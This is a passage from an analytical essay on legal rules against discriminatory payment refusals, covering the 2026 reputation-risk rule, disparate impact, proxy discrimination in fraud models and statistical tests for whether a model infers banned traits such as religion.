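The April 2026 rule on reputation risk binds only regulators. In *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (Federal Register, 2026), the OCC and FDIC promise that they "will not criticize, formally or informally, or take adverse action" against a bank based on reputation risk. They also may not encourage a bank to drop a customer because of the customer's "political, social, cultural, or religious views or beliefs". The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many other banks, proposed a parallel rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

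Some commenters asked the OCC and FDIC to also forbid banks themselves from dropping customers over reputation. Others wanted banks to report every account they closed or to give customers written reasons. The agencies replied that these requests were outside the scope of a rule about their own conduct. Yet in a statement published the day the rule was finalised, Gould accused both "regulators and banks" of using reputation risk as a pretext (OCC, 2026). A bank that still worries about bad publicity can lower its threshold for transfers to a controversial charity without breaking the rule. The rule will probably do more to reduce banks' fear of regulators, since an examiner can no longer openly raise reputation as a concern.

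Even so, the rule contains some of the most careful drafting against pretext in this area, and a legislator could adapt it for banks. It defines reputation risk "regardless of how the risk is labeled", so an examiner can't escape it by choosing another name. The agencies also explain what they would treat as evidence of a hidden motive:

- a weak or unsupported justification for an action that harms a religious group or a lawful business
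- different treatment of similar parties without an explanation
- an action that shuts a group out completely, since real risks are seldom so uniformly high

An inspector could look for all three in a bank's refusals. If a bank blocks every transfer to one charity but allows transfers of the same size to a similar charity in the same country, it should have to explain the difference.

Under the rule, examiners may not push a bank to drop a customer "solely" because the customer is in a politically disfavoured but lawful business. The agencies kept "solely" so that they could still act on ordinary financial risks at such a business, and said they would watch for evasion. In a rule for payment firms, the same word would exempt nearly every automated refusal, because a fraud model may combine hundreds of inputs and almost never refuses a payment solely because of one of them. A drafter could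 instead base the test on whether the payment would have gone through if the trait had been different.

### Banning effects

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait or a stand-in for it, from disparate impact, which means worse results for a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The clauses so far mainly address disparate treatment. A clause on disparate impact might read:

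> A payment firm shall not wrongly refuse a protected group's payments at more than 1.5 times the rate for other customers, unless it shows that no less harmful method would control fraud equally well.

The inspector only needs to know how many legitimate payments the model refused in each group, not what is inside the model. In the earlier invented example, the false refusal rate was 2.3% for one group and 0.3% for everyone else. The first rate is nearly eight times the second, so the bank would have to justify its method or change it.

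This clause is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, but a bank could still try. It might count a refusal as false only if the customer complained and the bank agreed, which would remove most false refusals from the figures. It might also record a payment as "abandoned by the customer" when someone gives up at an extra confirmation step. Worse, the bank could meet the limit by raising the false refusal rate for other customers from 0.3% to 1.6%, which would lower the ratio to about 1.4. About 11,700 more legitimate payments would fail, and the group that the clause was meant to protect would gain nothing.

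Regulation B contained an effects clause until 21 July 2026. This "effects test" prohibited neutral lending practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

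The CFPB still prohibits proxies, but a neutral criterion is now unlawful only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait. A lender that uses postcodes to avoid Black applicants still breaks the law. But if a model learns the same pattern from past data, the pattern may be unintended. A harder case is a lender that discovers the pattern in testing and keeps the model because it is profitable. The lender might well win, because American courts have usually treated knowing that a practice harms a group as different from wanting to harm it.

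The argument over this change is partly about statutory wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids landlords and others to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB reasons that this phrase refers to results and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar language. Its critics cite a 1976 Senate report as evidence that agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and point out that federal agencies had read the Act that way for decades. A legislator who wants a payments rule to cover effects should write that into the operative clause, because a later regulator may give little weight to a committee report.

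People also disagree about what effects clauses do in practice. Some supporters of the change argued that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will start using race or sex to balance them. Opponents replied that intent is very hard to prove and that the effects test matters most for automated models. I think the opponents have the better argument about models, because a pattern that emerges in training leaves no written evidence of intent, such as an email.

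The exception for firms that have no less harmful method also limits the pressure to balance results, because a bank with a good reason for the gap can keep its model.

In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the change. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court. Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

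The OCC and FDIC considered an effects clause for their rule and rejected it. They feared that it would stop examiners from dealing with real financial risks whenever the remedy happened to affect a particular industry or belief. A legislator with the same worry could require an investigation when the gap is large, rather than treat it as a violation.

### Credit law and payments law

Much American anti-discrimination law in finance covers only credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", so a customer who buys the €240 coat with a credit card may have some protection. A customer who uses a debit card or bank transfer is not borrowing, so the Act does not protect them. Even for credit, the Act prohibits discrimination based on religion but not on political opinion or line of business. Section 1981, an older civil rights statute, prohibits racial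 discrimination in contracts generally, but only if it is intentional, and does not cover religion or politics.

EU law goes further on accounts. The Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 prohibits banks from discriminating against consumers legally resident in the EU who apply for or use a payment account, on grounds including religion and political opinion. It is less clear whether the directive helps someone whose bank has refused a single payment.

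The gap in American law makes the CFPB's position awkward. The agency told Congress in its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (CFPB, 2025) that it had stopped using disparate impact and would prioritize "intentional discrimination and debanking". Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that the agency's pledge to crack down on discriminatory debanking could conflict with the limits of its authority and its commitment to avoid "novel legal theories".

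The CFPB mainly protects people who use financial products for personal, family or household purposes, whereas many debanking complaints come from businesses and campaign groups. In Troutman Pepper Locke's February 2026 podcast *Signs of Life at the CFPB*, a lawyer doubted that the agency had much of a "jurisdictional hook" for acting on debanking. Outside credit, the agency would probably have to argue that debanking is an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice. It tried a similar argument in 2022, when it told its examiners to treat discrimination in any financial product as unfair, but a federal court in Texas rejected that argument in 2023.

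Processors and card networks may face more pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices by companies that are not banks. In March 2026 its chairman sent warning letters about debanking to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. These letters are not rules, however, and Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), which mentions them, describes a bank's relationship with its customers as mainly one of "contract and choice".

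### What a list catches and what it misses

Lists of banned traits are still worth having. They work well against open policies of exclusion, such as the sector restrictions the OCC found at the nine largest banks. They are also easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare a list of fields with a list of banned traits in a day or so, without any data on customers' religion or politics.

A list can also create evidence of intent, which matters more now that Regulation B requires intent for proxies. For example, a bank might delete a field for merchants' political affiliation, and an engineer might then build a new field from slogans on the merchants' websites to recover the lost accuracy. This would look like ordinary model development if there were no ban, but under a ban the engineer's notes may show that the bank knew what it had to remove and set out to replace it.

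The first weakness of a list of forbidden features is that it can leave traits out. The executive order covers politics, religion and lawful business but omits disability and ethnic origin, while the credit statute has almost the opposite gaps. A longer list would help, but only with traits that people already recognise. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warned that an AI system can invent new classes of people that do not correlate with any protected trait. For example, a payment model might penalise people who use old phones and make most of their payments at night. No discrimination statute protects that group, although its members may be night-shift workers who have done nothing suspicious. A list of banned traits would not help them, but a narrow list of permitted inputs could keep the phone's age out of the model,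 and a limit on each customer's false refusals might also help.

It is harder to decide whether to ban lawful risk factors that overlap with listed traits. Reputation risk was an easy case for the OCC and FDIC because the OCC found that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it accounted for its other ratings, so a ban would not make those predictions worse. The destination of a transfer, by contrast, can be strong evidence of both the risk of sanctions violations and the sender's national origin or religion. Banning its use will cause banks to miss some real crime, but Somali and Syrian customers will bear more of the refusals if the law permits it. The reputation rule settles a similar conflict in favour of risk control by exempting sanctioned people and countries and letting examiners consider conduct that creates a financial risk, even if it stems from a belief.

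Pretext is also most likely under that exemption. The agencies acknowledged that anti-money-laundering supervision is broad enough to become a cover for pursuing reputation risk, and they forbade examiners to use it that way. Banks could also use money-laundering controls as a pretext, as the OCC warned in its review. If a bank blocks a charity's transfers because it dislikes the charity, an inspector who has only the list of inputs will see "destination country" with a lawful explanation, and will have to compare similar customers to find out whether the explanation is true.

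## Why removing a feature does not remove the information

A payment's destination country is an obvious proxy for national origin, and a careful legislator could restrict its use. A bank's records also contain many less obvious proxies. Where customers buy food, when they spend most and whom they send money to may together indicate their religion, even if no field records it. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, meaning that a combination of other inputs carries information about the trait. A model trained without a field for the trait may therefore score customers much as it would have with one.

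### From redlining to redundant encoding

The classic example is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, usually because the residents were Black or poor. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that deleting every sensitive field from a file of past decisions is not enough to prevent discrimination when background knowledge, such as a census, is available.

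*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of that work by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives an example with invented numbers. A lender's file has no field for race. In the file, 25% of people in New York have a bad credit rating, but 95% of those in one neighbourhood do. According to the census, 80% of that neighbourhood's residents are Black. Out of 100 applicants there, 80 would be Black and only 5 would not have a bad rating. Even if all 5 were Black, the other 75 Black applicants, about 94% of the 80, would have one. Anyone with the file and a census table can therefore work out that Black applicants in that neighbourhood get bad ratings at a rate at least 3.7 times the city average.

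Dwork and colleagues (2011) listed redundant encoding in the "catalog of evils" in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They warned that months or years of online activity may contain a person's group membership "holographically", meaning spread throughout the history. They cited an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences of his male Facebook friends, so deleting his own entry would not have hidden the answer. They also noted that such encodings can do harm even if nobody has noticed them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, rejected "fairness through unawareness", the usual name for leaving the trait out, because of redundant encoding.

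Lawyers know the problem mainly from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's 2016 article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. As Zuiderveen Borgesius summarises it, the article lists proxies as one of five ways a model can discriminate without anyone intending it. The others are the choice of what to predict, the labelling of past cases, data collection and feature selection.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example based on German credit records in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. A rule that approves single men buying cars therefore treats every real applicant the same as a rule that approves single people buying cars, but only the first uses sex as an input. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of rules can be built wherever a proxy of this kind exists. An inspector who checks only the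 list of inputs would fail the first rule and pass the second.

The neighbourhood in the redlining example is a simple proxy, because it reveals the trait by itself. Being single and buying a car form a joint proxy, because they reveal the trait only together. A legislator can list the simple proxies people already know about, but joint proxies are much harder to list because each part looks harmless.

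### Three weak clues

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 (2%) belong to a religious minority. Three purchase patterns each occur among 10% of the other customers but among 50%, 40% and 60% of the minority, making them 5, 4 and 6 times as common there. These numbers are invented.

| Pattern | Minority customers | Other customers | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops at certain grocers | 1,000 | 9,800 | 9.3% |
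| Spends more before a certain festival | 800 | 9,800 | 7.5% |
| Pays certain online bookshops | 1,200 | 9,800 | 10.9% |
| All three | 240 | 98 | 71% |

No single pattern is strong evidence that a customer belongs to the minority. Someone who shops at those grocers is about ten times as likely to be outside the minority as in it. The figures in the last row hold if the patterns are independent of one another, both within the minority and outside it. The share of minority customers with all three patterns is then 50% × 40% × 60%, or 12%, which is 240 people. Among the others it is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, which is 98 people.

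The same result follows from multiplying odds. The odds that a random customer belongs to the minority are 2 to 98. Each pattern multiplies them by its own ratio:

odds with all three patterns = (2/98) × 5 × 4 × 6 ≈ 2.45,

and odds of 2.45 to 1 are a probability of about 71%. A decision tree can reach this group of 338 people with three yes-or-no questions, none of which mentions religion. A rule that banned every input that by itself raised the probability above 20% would allow all three questions.

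The 71% figure depends heavily on the three patterns being independent. Habits tend to occur together, and customers from the same country but of another religion might share all three. If 980 of the other customers had all three patterns instead of 98, the minority share of that group would fall from 71% to about 20%. The patterns are also strong evidence for only a few people. Of the 2,000 minority customers, 1,760 lack at least one pattern, and the 240 who have none look less like members of the minority than a random customer does. With more patterns, a model can identify more of the minority customers, and a fraud model may have hundreds of inputs.

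### Two conditions for harm

A model that could infer a trait does not necessarily use it. Training gives weight to a combination of inputs only if it helps the model predict the label, such as "fraudulent". A proxy can therefore cause harm only if the inputs reveal the trait and the trait helps predict the label.

If the second condition fails, the trait can be recovered from the inputs, but the model does not use it. Suppose the minority's payments are fraudulent exactly as often as everyone else's. Grouping those 338 customers separately would not improve the predictions, so training would not favor it. A test of the inputs would still show that they reveal religion, so the tests in the next section also have to cover the scores.

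In other cases the trait predicts the label because the risk really differs. For instance, criminals might call members of the minority, pretend to be from an immigration office, and trick some of them into sending money. Transfers from the group would then be fraudulent more often, although the customers are the victims. A model that stopped more of those transfers would protect some members but block legitimate transfers by many others.

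Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, a law review article on credit pricing, distinguishes two versions of this case. Sometimes a trait predicts an outcome only because it stands in for something missing from the data, as race may for wealth when a lender predicts default. Better data then reduce the need for the trait. But a trait can also bear on the outcome directly, as age may bear on a borrower's future income. More data then only make the trait easier to reconstruct, and eventually a model without the field may make the same predictions as a model with it. Religion probably has little direct effect on payment fraud, so better data should usually reduce the need for it. For example, if the bank could tell that a customer was on the phone to a stranger while making the transfer, it would have less use for anything that correlates with religion.

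Third, the labels may be biased. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 transfers involve laundered money, both for the minority and for everyone else. Analysts examine 60% of the minority's transfers but only 20% of everyone else's, and identify every case of laundering among the transfers they examine. The bank will then record 6 cases per 10,000 transfers for the minority and 2 for everyone else. A model trained on those records would treat the minority as three times as risky, although the true risk is the same.

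Deleting the religion field does not correct this. If everyone makes the same number of transfers, the records of the 338 customers with all three patterns show about 4.8 cases per 10,000 (71% of these customers have a rate of 6 and 29% have a rate of 2). The average for the whole bank is about 2.1. A model that fits these records well would therefore give those customers more than twice the average score, including the 98 who do not belong to the minority. If the bank then sends high-scoring transfers to its analysts, they will find more cases in that group because they look there more often, and the next model will be trained on even more lopsided records.

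Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts a similar case from the 1980s. A British medical school based a program for sorting applicants on earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. A medical journal observed that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system.

Past refusals can also bias the records, because banks never discover many of their false refusals. If a bank labels a refused payment as fraud, the refusal becomes evidence for further refusals. If it leaves refused payments out of the training data, the legitimate ones never count in the group's favour.

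### How much biased labels matter

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how biased labels affect models that have no field for the trait. They used seven datasets, including income, credit and medical-image data. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data, then tested the models on unaltered data.

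In the income data, a simple model correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. The gap was originally 8 percentage points. Flipping 20% of the high-earning women's labels raised it to 21 points, and flipping all the high-earning women's labels raised it to 55.

The size of the effect depended on how well the other inputs revealed the trait. Ceccon and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for sex in the income data was 0.93. In the two datasets where it was below 0.7, the gap did not grow significantly even when the researchers flipped every favourable label in the group. Removing the inputs most closely related to the trait, one after another, also weakened the effect of the biased labels.

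This is good evidence for both conditions, because the experimenters controlled the bias themselves. It also supports input bans more than critics of "unawareness" usually admit, since a model with weak proxies could not easily direct the bias at the group. But the bias still had an effect in one of the weak-proxy datasets, where the model became worse at identifying deserving people in both groups. A payment model in that position might spread its false refusals more evenly without making fewer of them.

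The experiments also suggest that simply collecting more records about the disadvantaged group would not narrow the gap much. Leaving that group out of the training data altogether made little difference to the gap in most of the datasets. More transfers from a minority will not help a bank much if the same analysts label them in the same way.

None of the datasets concerned payments, and real labels are rarely as wrong as the most extreme ones in the experiment. The results probably apply better to money-laundering models, which learn from analysts' suspicions, than to card fraud models.

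### Removing race from a mortgage model

Gillis tested input bans on a hypothetical lender, using real mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The lender trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers, using more than 40 variables that did not include race. When Gillis applied the model to another 2,000 borrowers, it still predicted higher default risk for minority applicants than for white ones.

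Gillis then also removed the ten variables that correlated most with race. The gap between the two groups' median predictions narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing had little to do with race, because a model with fewer variables gives more similar predictions for any two borrowers.

In a separate test, Gillis predicted protected traits from the remaining variables, with an AUC of 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. Gillis also reports that ordinary mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black better than the census equivalent of postcodes did. Postcodes are the usual example of a proxy, so a legislator relying on intuition might ban them and leave better predictors in place.

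An important weakness of the simulation is that the Boston data do not record who defaulted. Gillis instead generated defaults from a model of which applications lenders had turned down, scaled to match published default rates. If those lenders had treated minority applicants unfairly, the simulated defaults would include some of that unfairness. The gap could therefore reflect real differences in risk, bias in the simulated defaults, or both. It could also persist because the groups differ in income and debt, even if the model does not reconstruct race.

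The finding that other variables reveal traits applies well to payments, because a bank's payment history contains much more information than Gillis's variables, most of which were traditional ones from mortgage lending. The size of the gap does not carry over, because it depends on what the model predicts and who supplied the labels.

Gillis also shows that removing a trait can make a gap wider. Suppose able people repay loans more reliably, but a lender can't observe ability and uses college attendance instead. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, lacking a degree is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white borrower. A model that has the race field can adjust for this, while a blind model treats a missing degree the same way for everyone. In payments, a large transfer abroad on payday might be a warning sign for most customers but routine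 for migrants who support their families. A blind model trained mainly on other customers could refuse too many of the migrants' transfers, unless each customer's history showed that the transfer was normal.

### Removing criminal records from job applications

Field evidence on withholding information comes from hiring. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal records on application forms, partly to help Black men, who are more likely to have records. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. They randomly varied each applicant's race, signalled by name, and whether he had a criminal record.

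Before "ban the box" laws, employers that asked about criminal records called white applicants back slightly more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. Afterwards the gap was more than four times as large, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Starr and Agan find that ‘ban the box’ laws may increase employment discrimination*. Employers who could no longer see applicants' records probably guessed from race who had one. In a research brief, Agan and Starr called the policy "counterproductive" for reducing racial disparity when used alone.

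Other researchers disagree about the wider effects. Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* reports that the economist Jennifer Doleac found lower employment after the laws among Black and Hispanic men without college degrees. Shoag and Veuger, by contrast, concluded that the laws help low-skilled African American workers and probably harm women. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* notes that the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, has published a critique of the unfavourable studies. The article also describes broad agreement that the laws help people with records. Random assignment makes Agan and Starr's result strong evidence of how employers treated applications, but they measured callbacks rather than hiring, so the laws could still have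 a more favourable effect on employment.

The laws removed the criminal record and left race visible, whereas a ban on protected traits does the opposite. The experiment is therefore most relevant to rules that take away information about individuals. Suppose a narrow list of permitted inputs left out the payer's history with the payee. An honest customer who had sent money to the same charity every month for five years would lose the best evidence in their favour, and the model would probably give more weight to the destination country.

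We should not expect the same fourfold increase in payments. Employers may have exaggerated the link between race and criminal records, whereas a model estimates such links from its training data. Its estimates should not be exaggerated if the labels are accurate, but with biased labels they could be as exaggerated as an employer's.

### Removing sex from insurance prices

The EU's ban on using sex in insurance is closer to the clause a payments rule would contain, because it removed the trait itself from pricing. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down, effective December 2012, an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices. Sex predicts some insurance costs. Gillis gives the example of annuities, which pay an income for life and cost more to provide to women because women often live longer.

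A man and a woman who give an insurer the same answers should now get the same price. But a car insurer can still ask about occupation, type of car and annual mileage, all of which differ on average between men and women. If young men still pay more on average, insurers may have replaced sex with proxies, or young men may drive further in more powerful cars. Comparing average premiums before and after the ban cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to get quotes for drivers who differ only in occupation, and check whether quotes for jobs held mostly by men rose relative to the others after the ban.

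Anyone can run that test on insurers, because insurers give quotes to invented drivers. Researchers can't send thousands of invented payments through a bank, so equivalent evidence on refusals would have to come from the bank's records or from a regulator with access to them.

### When an input ban works

The best argument for input bans is that they remove the direct weight on a trait and that a firm can prove it has complied. Gillis, who opposes relying on them, concedes this. A lender can show that its model has no race field and that two applicants who differ only in race get the same score, while a loan officer who has met an applicant can't show that race played no part in the decision.

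Bans also express a norm, even if the merits of leaving protected traits out "may be mostly symbolic", as *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) suggests. American credit law forbids lenders to penalise people for receiving public assistance, even though the source of someone's income may help predict default. Legislators decided that individuals should not be treated worse because of their group's average risk. A payments rule could apply the same principle to religion, and bank staff would then know that higher accuracy does not justify using it.

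How much a ban helps depends on how much the remaining inputs reveal about the banned one. In the earlier example, a model trained on the biased laundering records with the religion field would score every minority customer at 6 per 10,000 and everyone else at 2. Without that field, and with only the three patterns as inputs, the average score is about 2.8 for the minority and 2.1 for the others. The ban removes more than four-fifths of the gap, although the labels are as biased as before. If the model gets three more independent patterns of the same strengths, the ban removes only about three-fifths. The benefit shrinks towards zero as the number of informative inputs grows.

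Averages overstate how much the ban helps some customers, because a bank acts on scores above a threshold. Suppose it holds transfers from everyone who scores above 4. With the religion field, it would hold the transfers of all 2,000 minority customers. With only the three patterns, it holds those of 240 minority customers and 98 others. The ban spares 1,760 minority customers, but members of the minority are still 120 times as likely as other customers to have their transfers held.

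An input ban therefore works best on short, fixed rules. If a bank refuses online payments above €1,000 from new devices when the customer has a foreign passport, deleting the passport condition removes nearly all of nationality's influence, since the amount and the age of the device reveal little about nationality. A ban can also be enough for a learned model whose few inputs are only weakly related to the trait, as in the two datasets where biased labels had no significant effect on the gap. A bank that screens transfers using years of purchases, payee names and reference lines cannot assume that a ban will be enough.

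## Testing whether a payment model can infer a banned trait

A bank that has deleted the religion field can't tell from the list of remaining inputs whether its model still infers religion. It has to test for that, and so does a supervisor who wants to check the bank's answer. The test has four steps:

1. Find out which customers in a sample have the trait.
2. Check each input separately for values that reveal the trait.
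3. Train a second model to predict the trait from all the inputs together.
4. Check whether the payment model's scores shift with the inferred trait among payments that are equally risky.

The bank needs the last step because a model may ignore a trait that its inputs reveal.

### Finding out who has the trait

The most direct method is to ask customers about the trait. In the earlier example, a bank has 100,000 customers, 2% of whom belong to a religious minority. If it surveys 10,000 customers at random and 3,000 reply, only about 60 of the replies will come from the minority, or fewer if its members worry about what the bank will do with the answer. The bank could recruit more of them through community organisations, but the payments of people active in those organisations probably reveal their religion more clearly than other members' payments do, so the test would overstate how well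 the model can infer religion.

American lenders usually estimate race instead. As Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain, the law generally bars them from recording it for loans other than mortgages. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a customer's surname *s* with their neighbourhood *g* to estimate the probability that they belong to group *r*:

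P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) P(*g* | *r′*),

where the sum runs over all the groups. P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually from census tables. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the whole group that lives in that neighbourhood.

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 60% of people with a certain surname belong to A. The customer's neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of group A and 0.1% of group B. The probability that the customer belongs to A is then

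(0.6 × 0.0002) / (0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.4 × 0.001) ≈ 23%.

The formula assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. The assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nevertheless relied on such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether the estimates were reliable enough for cases with such large consequences.

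There is no good equivalent for religion or politics. The US census doesn't ask about religion, so it has no surname tables for it. A name may suggest a Muslim or Sikh family background, but not whether the customer practises the religion or donates to its charities. Some American states record voters' party registration in files that outsiders can obtain. A bank could match those files to its customers, but it would then hold the information that a ban on political inputs was meant to keep from it.

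### Testing one input at a time

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test for single inputs. Sharma works at the online lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The tester divides an input's values into regions, such as ranges of amounts or individual merchants, and calculates the group's share of the customers in each. The test flags the input if the share in any region reaches

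T = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π),

where π is the group's share of all customers and *B* is the strength of evidence that the tester requires. A region has strength 19 if its values are 19 times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. The formula is the odds calculation from the three purchase patterns, rearranged to give a share. With *B* = 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half the customers, about 37% for a group of 3%, and about 28% for the 2% minority.

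The threshold has to vary in this way to treat groups equally. A fixed threshold of 95% would give small minorities almost no protection, because a region would need a strength of about 614 to count as a proxy for a group of 3%, but only 4.75 for a group of 80%.

Many firms use an average measure instead, such as the correlation between an input and the trait. Averages miss small groups of customers for whom the input reveals the trait. Suppose 100 of the bank's customers have paid a certain religious bookshop, and 90 of them belong to the minority. A payment to that shop is strong evidence of religion, since 90% is far above the 28% threshold. But the other 1,910 members of the minority have never shopped there, so the correlation is only about 0.2 and the AUC is 0.52, barely better than guessing.

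Sharma found the same weakness in simulated data. When members of the group were concentrated in one range of a numeric input, their share in the most revealing region reached 91%, while the correlation stayed at 0.02. In a census dataset, another average measure, mutual information, ranked being from the United States as a better sign of Asian or Pacific Islander race than being from China, India or Vietnam. Mutual information gives higher scores to values that are slightly informative about many people, and few people in the data came from those three countries.

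To flag any region for the 2% minority, the bank would need regions that each hold less than about 7% of its customers. Sharma's experiments divide numeric inputs into ten equal groups, which would be too large. A tenth of the bank's customers is 10,000 people, so even if all 2,000 members of the minority fell into the same tenth, their share would be 20%, below the 28% threshold.

But smaller regions produce more false alarms. If two of a shop's three customers belong to the minority, their share is 67%, but this could easily be chance. Sharma therefore suggests comparing the threshold with the low end of the range of plausible shares. For two customers out of three, the low end is about 24%, so the shop passes. For 20 out of 30, it is about 52%, so the shop fails. A bank that tests thousands of merchants will still flag some by chance, so it should retest the flagged merchants on customers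 it has not yet used.

The choice of *B* can decide whether an input counts as a proxy. In Californian census data, Sharma found that people in the racial category "some other race" made up 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Education is therefore a proxy at *B* = 3, where the threshold is 28%, but not at *B* = 19, where it is 72%. Sharma leaves the choice to the firm and suggests using inputs that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as a guide. A supervisor should be careful with that advice, because it lets a firm treat whatever it already uses as the standard.

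Estimated labels make proxies look weaker than they are. In Sharma's example, the group is half the population, and the estimates assign a 90% probability to every true member and 10% to everyone else. A region that is 95% members will appear to be only 86%, and the input will pass. The tester can correct for this by lowering the threshold to 86%, but needs a sample with known labels to measure the errors. The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the input under test. That assumption fails for addresses if the labels were estimated from addresses, so a bank can't use surname-and-address estimates to find out how much its customers' postcodes reveal about race.

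The most important limit is that the test covers only simple proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. The three purchase patterns have strengths of 5, 4 and 6, so each passes easily at *B* = 19. But if the patterns are independent, the weakest pair has a strength of 5 × 4 = 20, which exceeds *B*, and all three together have a strength of 120.

### Testing all the inputs together

To find joint proxies, the tester trains a second model, called a probe, to predict the trait from all the payment model's inputs. The tester measures the probe's accuracy on labelled customers kept out of the training, because the probe could otherwise score well by memorising the 60 members of the minority in the survey. As a further check against false alarms, the tester can shuffle the labels at random and retrain the probe. The AUC should then fall to about 0.5, and if it doesn't, the test contains a mistake.

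With only the three purchase patterns as inputs, the best possible probe has an AUC of about 0.87. AUC is also an average, so it could hide a group in which the minority is concentrated. The tester can look for such a group by treating the probe's estimate as another input and applying Sharma's threshold to it. The 338 customers with all three patterns would have the highest estimates, and the minority makes up 71% of them, far above the 28% limit.

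Real payment data can be just as revealing. Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Event sequence metric learning*, predicted customers' age group and sex from two public sets of bank transactions. They first trained a neural network, without any information about age or sex, to turn each person's payment history into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. They cut several slices from each history and adjusted the network until slices from the same person had similar embeddings and slices from different people did not. They then trained a separate model to predict the traits from these embeddings.

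| Inputs to the final prediction | Age group (accuracy) | Sex (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 hand-built features | 62.6% | 0.875 |
| Embeddings only | 63.9% | 0.872 |
| Embeddings, with the network retrained to predict the trait | 64.3% | 0.888 |
| Guessing | 25% | 0.5 |

The accuracy expected from guessing a person's age group is based on *Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models* (2024), which describes the four age groups as equal in size.

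These results are strong given that the age dataset contained only the date, merchant type and amount of each payment, and the sex dataset was nearly as sparse. The hand-built features worked about as well as the embeddings, so the traits can be inferred from payments without a neural network. A bank that uses older models therefore has no reason to skip this test.

The training method, now known as CoLES, also explains why embeddings preserve traits. According to *Learning Transactions Representations for Information Management in Banks* (2024), it favours embeddings that describe the customer as a whole over ones that describe a passing state. To recognise that slices from March and October belong to the same person, a network needs characteristics that stay the same between them, as sex and age group do. A table from Babaev and colleagues shows that someone who has only the embedding can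 make a good guess at the customer's sex. This weakens their argument that embeddings protect privacy, even if they are right that nobody can reconstruct the exact payments from an embedding.

The figures do not apply directly to religion or politics. Nearly everyone's shopping reflects their age somewhat, but a customer's religion might not show in their payments at all, or might be obvious from a single monthly donation. A probe for religion could have a modest AUC and still predict religion with near certainty for a few hundred people. A biased model could single out those people most easily.

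### The large transaction models

Payment firms are now building foundation models, which learn general patterns from billions of payments and can then serve many purposes. A firm can use the model to detect fraud or feed its embeddings, which are lists of numbers, into other models. An embedding doesn't correspond to any one fact about the customer, so a legislator can't sensibly list its individual numbers as banned or permitted inputs.

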